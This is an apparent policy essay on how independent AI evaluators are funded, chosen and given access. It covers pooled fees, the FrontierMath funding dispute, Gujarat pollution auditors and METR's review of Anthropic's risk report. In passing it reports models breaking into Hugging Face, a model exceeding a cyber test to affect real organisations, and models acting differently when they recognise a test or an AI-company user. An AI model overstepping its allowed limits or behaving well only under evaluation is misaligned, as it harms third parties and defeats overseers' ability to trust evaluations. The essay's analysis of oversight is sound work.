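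The best defence of the accord is its speed. If the companies keep their word, all six will have auditors about three months after signing, which few legislatures could have managed. Londono (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* counters that a voluntary pledge won't slow any company down as long as it gains more from racing ahead than it loses from safety failures.

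Supporters of a pooled fee object that even a company that keeps every promise in the accord can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, and that the auditor knows this.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a new federal body, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. Private firms would still do the audits, but the clearinghouse would accredit them against minimum standards, collect fees from developers who opted in, and decide which firm audited which developer. Auditors would have no reason to please a developer to win repeat business. The federation also wants stable funding for new audit firms, which matters because a neutral body can't choose very well among two or three candidates.

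In their earlier plan for a voluntary fund, Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a large listed American company pays for its financial audit, and it would rise automatically as the industry grew. Two companies at the top of the range would together contribute more in a year than the UK AI Security Institute's budget. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period so that none became too close to one company.

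### Independent verification organizations

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, in which the fee is compulsory. It relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that an authority has licensed to assess whether AI systems meet set criteria. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and groups like theirs could gain from such a fund.

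American legislators have started to create IVOs without settling who should pay them. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for IVO status but doesn't require developers to use an IVO. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five IVOs, and a company that passes gets some help with its evidence in civil lawsuits. Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028. Its auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies, which is hard to reconcile with being paid directly by one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of these measures mentions no pooled fund.

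In their own design, an oversight body licenses the IVOs and reviews the quality of their work but conducts no evaluations. A separately governed fund administrator within this body collects the fees, assigns each job and pays for it. The law would require companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale, and a publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget.

To win a job, an IVO submits a plan that states the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence it will need. A committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure before comparing prices. The developer may object to an IVO if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it can't propose a replacement.

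The administrator pays the IVO in stages, for example after it collects its data, after it hands over its evidence and after it submits its report. The IVO must use competent evaluators and follow its plan. It earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, and it may not sell the developer advice on fixing the faults it finds. It may also conclude that it has too little evidence to decide, so a developer can't get a pass by withholding information.

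### A worked example

Suppose three developers fall under a law of this kind. All the numbers are invented.

| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Rate | Fee | Cost of its evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $9 billion | 0.1% | $9 million | $4 million |
| Medium | $1.8 billion | 0.05% | $0.9 million | $1.5 million |
| Small | $0.5 billion | 0.02% | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |

The fees add up to $10 million. The administrator divides them among the five accounts that Kalkar and colleagues propose:

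| Account | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | The three evaluations | $6 million |
| Protected reserve | Retests, replication and incident response | $2 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable methods, training and tests of evaluators' skill | $1 million |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across evaluations | $0.4 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits | $0.6 million |

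The medium developer sells a chatbot for doctors. The criteria allow dangerous dosing errors in at most 2% of answers, and the IVO finds them in 6%. The developer complains that the IVO used the wrong test setup, but the IVO has already delivered its report and received its full $1.5 million.

The administrator pays a second IVO $300,000 from the reserve to repeat the disputed part. Neither the developer nor the first IVO can veto this. The second IVO finds errors in 5% of answers, so the objection fails and the developer has to fix the chatbot and have it tested again. If the second IVO had found errors in only 1%, the oversight body would have reviewed the first IVO's work and could have made that IVO redo any unsupported analysis at its own expense. An IVO can therefore lose money by doing careless work, but not by annoying the developer. Under the accord, the auditor could have lost next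 year's contract over the same dispute.

In this example, the reserve can pay for only six retests of this size, and a developer that can appeal for free has every reason to do so. Kalkar and colleagues want documented triggers for releasing the money, but somebody still has to decide how serious a complaint must be to qualify. They would also withhold findings from the administrator to keep it impartial, but the administrator probably can't choose reviewers for a disputed finding without learning something about it.

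Most of the money pays for individual evaluations rather than infrastructure that would outlast them. The account for shared methods gives time-limited grants, so a benchmark it funds could have the same repair problems as one built on a university grant.

### What the precedents support

No existing institution combines all the parts of this design. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, is the main model for the fee. The law requires companies to contribute, and they face legal action if they don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, oversees the board's budget. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so this precedent supports compulsory fees much better than it supports neutral assignment.

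Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer to having a neutral body assign the evaluator. It can order a review of a financial firm by an independent "skilled person", whom either the regulator or the firm appoints. The firm pays in both cases, so when the regulator appoints, the firm pays for a reviewer it didn't choose, without a pooled fund. An AI regulator with the legal power could copy this system fairly easily. But the authority orders these reviews for particular firms as the need arises, and routine testing of every important model would require a more regular process.

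Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, gets its money through an irrevocable trust. Meta initially put in $130 million over six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one early. This protects a member who rules against Meta, but the board as a whole still depends on Meta to keep adding money to the trust. A similar trust for AI evaluators would make it hard to punish them for one unfavorable report, but a company could still let the money run out.

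The Health Effects Institute studies the effects of air pollution. Its two main funders, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, could want different answers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. The institute is probably the best precedent for the shared-methods account. It is less relevant to evaluations of single products, since a study of exhaust fumes doesn't usually decide whether a company can release a particular car.

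The largest precedent in medicine is the FDA. Drug companies have helped pay for its reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, and Congress added fees for medical devices ten years later. Companies can't shop around for a lenient reviewer, but they do have a say in how quickly the FDA should reach decisions. The agency negotiates this with the industry before each renewal of the drug fees by Congress, every five years.

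The fees seem to have made the FDA faster. A 2005 analysis by Ernst Berndt and colleagues, *Industry funding of the FDA*, found that approval times fell considerably, with no clear change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The evidence on strictness is less reassuring. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 paper by Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need serious new warnings. FDA staff disputed the data.

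If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the deadlines attached to the money caused the harm, whether or not reviewers favoured the companies that paid. An AI fund could have the same problem even if developers never chose their evaluators. Letting the oversight body set the timetable would be safer than negotiating it with developers each time the fee is renewed.

### Who would control the administrator?

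A single administrator would have great power over evaluators. An auditor that loses a client now can look for another, but an IVO that displeased the fund could lose most of its market. Kalkar and colleagues would limit this power with published rules, rotation of assignments and fixed terms for the committee that awards them. Developers and IVOs could give technical advice but not vote. An independent auditor would check the fund's accounts each year and publish the results.

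These rules limit financial influence better than they limit the influence of shared opinions. There are few qualified evaluators, and many come from the same professional circles as the developers' staff, so they may agree with the developers about which risks matter without being paid to. Kalkar and colleagues propose certification and wider expertise, but concede that nobody yet has a good way to detect political or ideological conflicts of interest.

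Politicians could interfere too. The federation expects more partisan influence over federal agencies, yet its clearinghouse would be a federal body with power over every participating auditor's income. The White House's dealings with the American testing center make this a serious weakness. Kalkar and colleagues reply that the oversight body could be a nonprofit, like ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees. But a nonprofit would still need a law to collect compulsory fees, and Congress could change that law.

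Developers may also try to influence what the fund is for. Kalkar and colleagues cite a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold was an event that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Even with a neutral administrator, a fund limited to such risks might never pay to test whether a chatbot misses heart attacks.

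### Legislation and opt-in fees

Laws take time to come into force, and AI developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Kalkar and colleagues cite a gap of about two months between releases at the leading companies. At that rate, each company would release about six more models before the Illinois audits begin. Their design could also be slow in operation, because an IVO's finding applies only to the version it tested. If the administrator takes bids for every version, a model may be out of date before its evaluation starts. Standing contracts with several IVOs would be quicker, as long as the administrator still chose among them.

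A voluntary fund could start sooner. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The accord's signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The six companies could therefore begin by paying their auditors through a common fund, and Congress could make the payments compulsory later.

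If fees are opt-in, the developers most in need of testing can stay out. Rewards such as Connecticut's help in lawsuits might draw some of them in, and governments or hospitals could refuse to buy from developers that hadn't joined. But that refusal would hardly affect a developer that sells mainly to the public or gives its model away.

Opt-in fees also leave payers with leverage over the fund. In the worked example, the large developer contributes $9 million of the $10 million. If it could leave after a bad report, the administrator would have to worry about offending it, much as a hired auditor does now. Under a compulsory fee, the developer would have to keep paying. This leverage seems a stronger reason for compulsion than a few bad developers staying out, since it affects the evaluations of those who join.

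### Small developers

Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller firms, which would leave gaps across the market. A sliding fee reduces that risk. In the example, the small developer pays a fifth of the cost of its evaluation, and the large one covers most of the rest. The large developer may resent subsidising its competitors, but it also creates more of the work and has more to gain from public trust in AI.

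The work of being evaluated may burden a small company more than the fee. The company has to prepare documents, answer the evaluator's questions and perhaps delay a release, and a discount doesn't give it more staff to do this. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require evaluation only where the use is risky enough. A model might need an IVO if it's used to screen job applicants, but wouldn't if it's used to draft emails.

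This approach would be harder to apply in medicine than in frontier AI, because medicine has many small vendors whose products can perform differently from one hospital to the next. Evaluating a product at every hospital would cost far more than these vendors could pay. Kalkar and colleagues think that organisations using AI should eventually contribute as well, which would spread the cost but increase hospitals' expenses.

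A pooled fee might have rescued something like the Coalition for Health AI's assurance labs. A compulsory fee on vendors, with someone else choosing the lab, would have funded the labs without making them depend on the companies they tested, but it would have required legislation.

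## Does the source of money change the findings?

A pooled fee is worth the trouble only if evaluators go easier on the developers who hire them. If they don't, the auditors under the White House accord would do just as well, and no legislature would need to act. AI evaluation has produced little evidence on this so far. The field's best-known funding dispute concerns a mathematics benchmark, and the strongest studies are about factories, drug trials and bond markets.

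### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a math benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, which could take a researcher hours or days to solve, and Epoch kept the problems unpublished to prevent contamination. The best models solved about 2% of them. Epoch's first paper on the benchmark did not name a funder.

On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems in Epoch's math benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a line to the benchmark's paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians who had contributed to the benchmark still didn't know about OpenAI's support. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, recounts how the arrangement became a scandal in January after one of Epoch's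 contractors complained online.

Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch was still finishing that set a month after the o3 announcement. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

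Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only those who asked, which it later called a mistake. OpenAI paid for the test, owned the questions, ran the test on its own model and controlled when the public learned of its role.

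OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath problems was only verbal. One of its researchers, Nat McAleese, went further and said publicly that the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. The broader denial matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score.

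Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that this test would prove little, because OpenAI would see the held-out problems in advance and could pay mathematicians to solve them. He also rejected Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie, arguing that in a winner-take-all market, a false lead may benefit a company even if the truth comes out later. Romer predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3.

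He was wrong about that. Epoch published its own result in April 2025, and o3 scored about 10%, Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3*. There are several innocent explanations for the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better test setup or let the model compute for longer. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The model had changed too. According to BusinessGhana, ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, found that every released version of o3 used less computing power than that one.

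OpenAI's smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* contrasts OpenAI's figure of 32% with Epoch's 11%. A developer that runs its own test can choose favourable conditions without cheating, and an outsider who doesn't know them can't tell how much they contributed to the score.

Later models allow a more direct check. If seeing the solutions had helped OpenAI, its models should do better on those problems than on the ones Epoch held out. The results below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

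| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Both models did better on the held-out problems in Tier 4. This also partly answers Romer, because OpenAI has neither those 20 problems nor their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the held-out problems in the easier tiers, but neither this difference nor its Tier 4 difference is statistically significant. With only 53 solutions held out in the easier tiers, Epoch could easily miss a real advantage of 10 points. The figures show no sign of large-scale cheating, but they can't rule out a modest benefit, and they come from later models than o3.

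Mistakes in the problems may have distorted the scores more than OpenAI's access did. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI also lists an audit of FrontierMath's data among its work for OpenAI that year. If the audit led to the corrections, OpenAI helped to repair the trust in the benchmark that it had damaged.

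### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI still takes money from AI developers, but it has changed the terms. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, concedes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's exclusive access reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. He promises that Epoch will own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them, tell every contributor who is paying, and name the funders at release. OpenAI keeps its exclusive access to part of the original benchmark.

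A successor released in July 2026, FrontierMath: Open Problems, follows these rules. Epoch alone owns it. The problems are unsolved, so no developer can obtain an answer key, and a program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, but at launch OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Buyers may still gain an advantage, since they can check thousands of attempts automatically.

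A developer can also pay for an evaluation without getting such privileges. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model and provided computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over publication. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, though network errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and may have lowered the score. A single case proves little, but Epoch published the score even though xAI had presumably hoped for a better one.

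### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should hire an evaluator comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements honestly.

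The researchers, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took all 473 factories covered by the rule in two industrial regions and left about half under the old system. For the rest, they made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
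3. They sent an independent agency to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, without warning.
4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very clean result. The reforms cut these false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less.

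Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems and found that the same firms reported more truthfully when the factory could no longer hire, pay or dismiss them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Gujarat's old system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who cheated, but it rarely did more than a formal review of their reports. This is a warning for proposals that rely on accreditation and rotation while letting developers choose and pay their auditors.

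The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The rechecks may account for much of the effect. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year also helped. The money in the pool came from research funds, so the experiment didn't test charging the factories a fee.

The result probably carries over to AI in direction but not in size. Gujarat's auditors competed on price to supply paperwork that their clients didn't want. Evaluators such as METR depend on their reputations, and developers want accurate answers to at least some questions about their own models, so false reports are presumably much rarer. Rechecking is also harder in AI. An inspector can return to the same chimney a week later, but repeating an AI test may require an unreleased model, secret questions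 and the original test setup. Where physicians disagree about what makes a good answer, as they often did on HealthBench, a second evaluator can honestly get a different score.

The project also tested more frequent government inspections, with preliminary results reported in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year per factory, and inspectors recorded more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers suspect that too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. AI evaluators face a similar problem if developers can ignore their findings.

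### Drug and device studies

Medicine has much more evidence, though none of it comes from randomly assigning funders. In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published an updated review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues. It pooled 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 out of 100 other studies reported favourable effectiveness results, about 64 out of 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would be expected to do so.

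Some of this difference may not be bias, since a company may pay for large trials only of products it already expects to work. On the usual checks of study methods, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

This suggests that the influence comes mainly from decisions the usual checks don't cover. A company can publish only correct numbers and still favor its drug by comparing it with a poor dose of a rival's, choosing a flattering measure of success, or leaving a disappointing study unpublished.

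AI developers make similar choices when they pick the benchmark, the test setup and the amount of computing power, and when they decide which scores go on the release page. The two scores for o3 may both have been accurate measurements under different conditions. The drug evidence therefore applies fairly well to tests that developers run or design themselves.

The comparison with drug trials applies less well to public benchmarks. Repeating a large drug trial can take years, while anyone with a modest budget can rerun HealthBench within days, so a choice that favors the funder is easier to expose. A private test of an unreleased model is closer to a drug trial, because outsiders can't repeat it at all.

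### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies and banks that issued bonds usually paid for their own ratings, which investors relied on and many regulations referred to. Banks were bundling mortgages and other loans into complicated securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank could seek ratings from several agencies and use the most generous one. Many securities with top ratings later lost most of their value.

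The crash alone doesn't show that payment corrupted the ratings, since the agencies could have made an honest mistake about house prices, as many other people did. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that give more direct evidence of the cause. In one, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades, so someone at the agency could see the problem.

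Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, though the two agencies also differed in other ways.

The reforms left most of this arrangement in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, which reduced the pressure to give a good rating to get paid. The Dodd-Frank Act later restricted the other services they could sell to companies they rated. But Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

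AI evaluation looks most like the accord among the precedents from other fields. A few large developers will hire from a small group of evaluators, the work will repeat with every major model, and much of it will require judgment. The risk of bias should be greatest for a consulting firm that also hopes to sell the developer other services, and much smaller for an evaluator funded by grants. AI may be worse than finance in one respect, because a default exposes a bad bond rating, while a lenient finding about a rare catastrophic risk could go unchallenged for years.

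### Donors and staff

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still have close ties to them through its donors and staff. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The Forum said companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman responded by mapping the connections between the Forum's members, their donors and the AI companies.

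He says that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre funded by the movement, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

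Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell instead of AI companies, with a charity between them and the groups inspecting them. He expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He replies that the problem is structural, whatever any individual does, and that the public has to be able to trust an evaluator's independence.

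The map is good evidence that the field is closely connected, but it doesn't show that the connections changed any findings. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A donor with shares in a developer might want reassuring results, while one who fears catastrophe might want alarming ones. Leicht adds that developers can profit from alarming results too, since a model that can hack or scheme also sounds powerful. The drug industry is a poor comparison because its sponsors nearly always want the same answer.

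Leicht is concerned that the donors who fund prominent evaluators often also fund policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations. These donors are in effect campaigning for work that their other grantees would do. He cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California AI safety bill while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill lost some political support because of it. Such ties can damage evaluators even if all their findings are accurate.

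METR faced similar criticism in September 2026, after investigating how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety and benchmarking groups were too close to the leading companies.

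METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The dates matter because they mean the investigator's husband didn't yet hold the post during the investigation. But METR's funding policy doesn't cover family ties or job moves. Rules on when staff must disclose that they or close relatives are discussing a position would be more useful than arguing about dates afterwards.

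AI companies and safety officials also argue that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging its models, and that the research community has always been small. One of Epoch's founders, for example, left to start Apollo Research, and another left with three colleagues to found Mechanize, a company that builds data for automating work. Excluding everyone with such connections would leave very few people who could spot a flaw in a developer's safety case.

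The argument explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. It does suggest that changing the conditions in which evaluators work is more promising than looking for evaluators without connections. The same auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the better one. Outsiders aren't necessarily neutral either. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a large government contractor that evaluates AI for clients, and a firm like that depends on client relationships more than METR does.

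### Ranking the channels of influence

The strongest evidence of influence on findings concerns whether the organisation under test chooses its evaluator. The Gujarat experiment, the only randomised study among these cases, found a large effect when factories lost that choice. However, the experiment also changed payment and supervision, which may explain part of the effect.

Direct payment is linked to differences in findings. Credit ratings diverged more where more business was at stake, and sponsored drug studies favoured the sponsor more often. In both cases the payer usually had other powers too, such as choosing the agency or designing the study. Payment alone probably has less influence. Epoch's evaluation of Grok 4 suggests that an evaluator can take a developer's fee and still publish a poor score if the contract protects the evaluator.

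A veto on publication ranks third. It would help to explain the drug findings, because a sponsor that can withhold unfavorable studies doesn't need to falsify any. In AI, the FrontierMath contract shows that a developer can delay news of its own involvement until a time that suits it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI suppressed a score, but outsiders may never learn about a result that a developer successfully vetoes.

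There is weaker evidence that owning the test questions changes the findings. OpenAI's rights over FrontierMath gave it access that no rival had and clearly reduced trust in the results, but its later models show no reliable advantage on the problems whose solutions it holds. The comparison is too small to be conclusive.

The evidence on careers and personal ties consists of individual cases and maps of connections. It doesn't compare the findings of evaluators who have such ties with the findings of those who don't. The influence could still be considerable. Someone who hopes to work at a developer next year may soften a report without receiving any money or instruction, and that would be very hard to detect.

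## How much access evaluators need, and who can get it

An evaluator with no ties to a developer may still learn very little, because the developer usually decides what the evaluator can see. The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it wants to check.

| Level of access | Example of a claim that needs it |
|---|---|
| The public product | The chatbot tells users with chest pain to call an ambulance |
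| A version before release | The next model is safe enough to release |
| A version with safeguards off | The model can't break into a company's network, even for someone who gets around its safeguards |
| The model's reasoning and internals | The model doesn't behave well only because it has recognised a test |
| Company records and staff | The company monitors all the AI agents it uses internally, and somebody reads the alerts |

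The first two levels allow much the same tests, but a developer can still delay or change an unreleased model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a test just before release comes too late for some risks, because companies use models internally long before then. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

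An evaluator can't easily tell whether a model with safeguards is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. The UK AI Security Institute therefore tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately left the internet connected. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer connects these tests to the internet by default. Evaluators who want this level of access need secure computers as well as permission.

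Access to internals matters because models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless to evaluators but behave differently in use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do so visibly, so evaluators may have to examine their internals, which nobody can yet interpret very reliably.

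The fifth level concerns the company more than the model. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access like that of senior staff. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

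Evaluators who get one level of access don't always get the levels below it. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

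### Why access creates dependence

Developers grant most of this access voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues point out that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back without giving a reason.

The more access an evaluator has, the more it depends on the developer. A university that offends a developer can usually still buy the public product. But an evaluator that has spent months learning one company's internal systems can't use most of that knowledge elsewhere, so it has a reason to protect the relationship even if it takes no money from the company.

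Replacing an evaluator that has fallen out with a developer is hard too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluators without existing company relationships got limited access. In effect, a developer that controls access also chooses its evaluator, and the Gujarat experiment suggests this choice can greatly affect findings.

Other industries have solved this problem by law. Charnock and colleagues cite on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. American nuclear plants must provide office space for government inspectors, and bank examiners have a statutory right to examine a bank's affairs. These inspectors may still become too friendly with the staff, but the company can't revoke their access.

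### Who has obtained what

Governments have had some of the deepest access to models. The UK AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models and models without safeguards, but September's interruption showed that it is not guaranteed access to either. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the EU's AI Act lets it require access to general-purpose models, including their source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, so there is little record of how well they work.

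Charities have had the deepest access to companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

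Universities mostly work with the public product, which was enough for tests such as MedHELM and the Japanese version of HealthBench. Open-weight models allow much deeper testing, because anyone who has downloaded the files can study the model's internals or remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the files back. But the best closed models are some months ahead of the open ones, and the files don't include the company's records.

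Rivals can buy access to each other's released models too. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI went a little further and tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. But a developer is unlikely to show a competitor its internal records, because they may reveal how it trains its models.

Paid contractors have no clear advantage in getting access so far. Anthropic pays Accenture, and Kalkar and colleagues say the two companies are setting up a full evaluation practice. But METR got access to Anthropic without charging a fee. This suggests that expertise and an existing relationship matter more than payment, at least while there are so few qualified evaluators.

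### METR's two reports on Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of what the public gains when an outside evaluator gets access to a developer's confidential material. The work began with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The public version argues through a series of numbered claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. METR read a private version that included material Anthropic had left out of the public one.

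In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

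Anyone can compare METR's objections with the argument in the public report, but without the withheld examples, readers can't judge how serious the weaknesses in monitoring are. METR's view was also limited, because its fairly light review relied only on the private report. The reviewers could find gaps in Anthropic's account of its monitoring, but they didn't test the monitoring itself.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed only minor points of wording, clarification and method after Anthropic's comments. The publication of such a critical review is good evidence that Anthropic didn't abuse its veto here. But if a developer blocked a review, the public might never know it existed.

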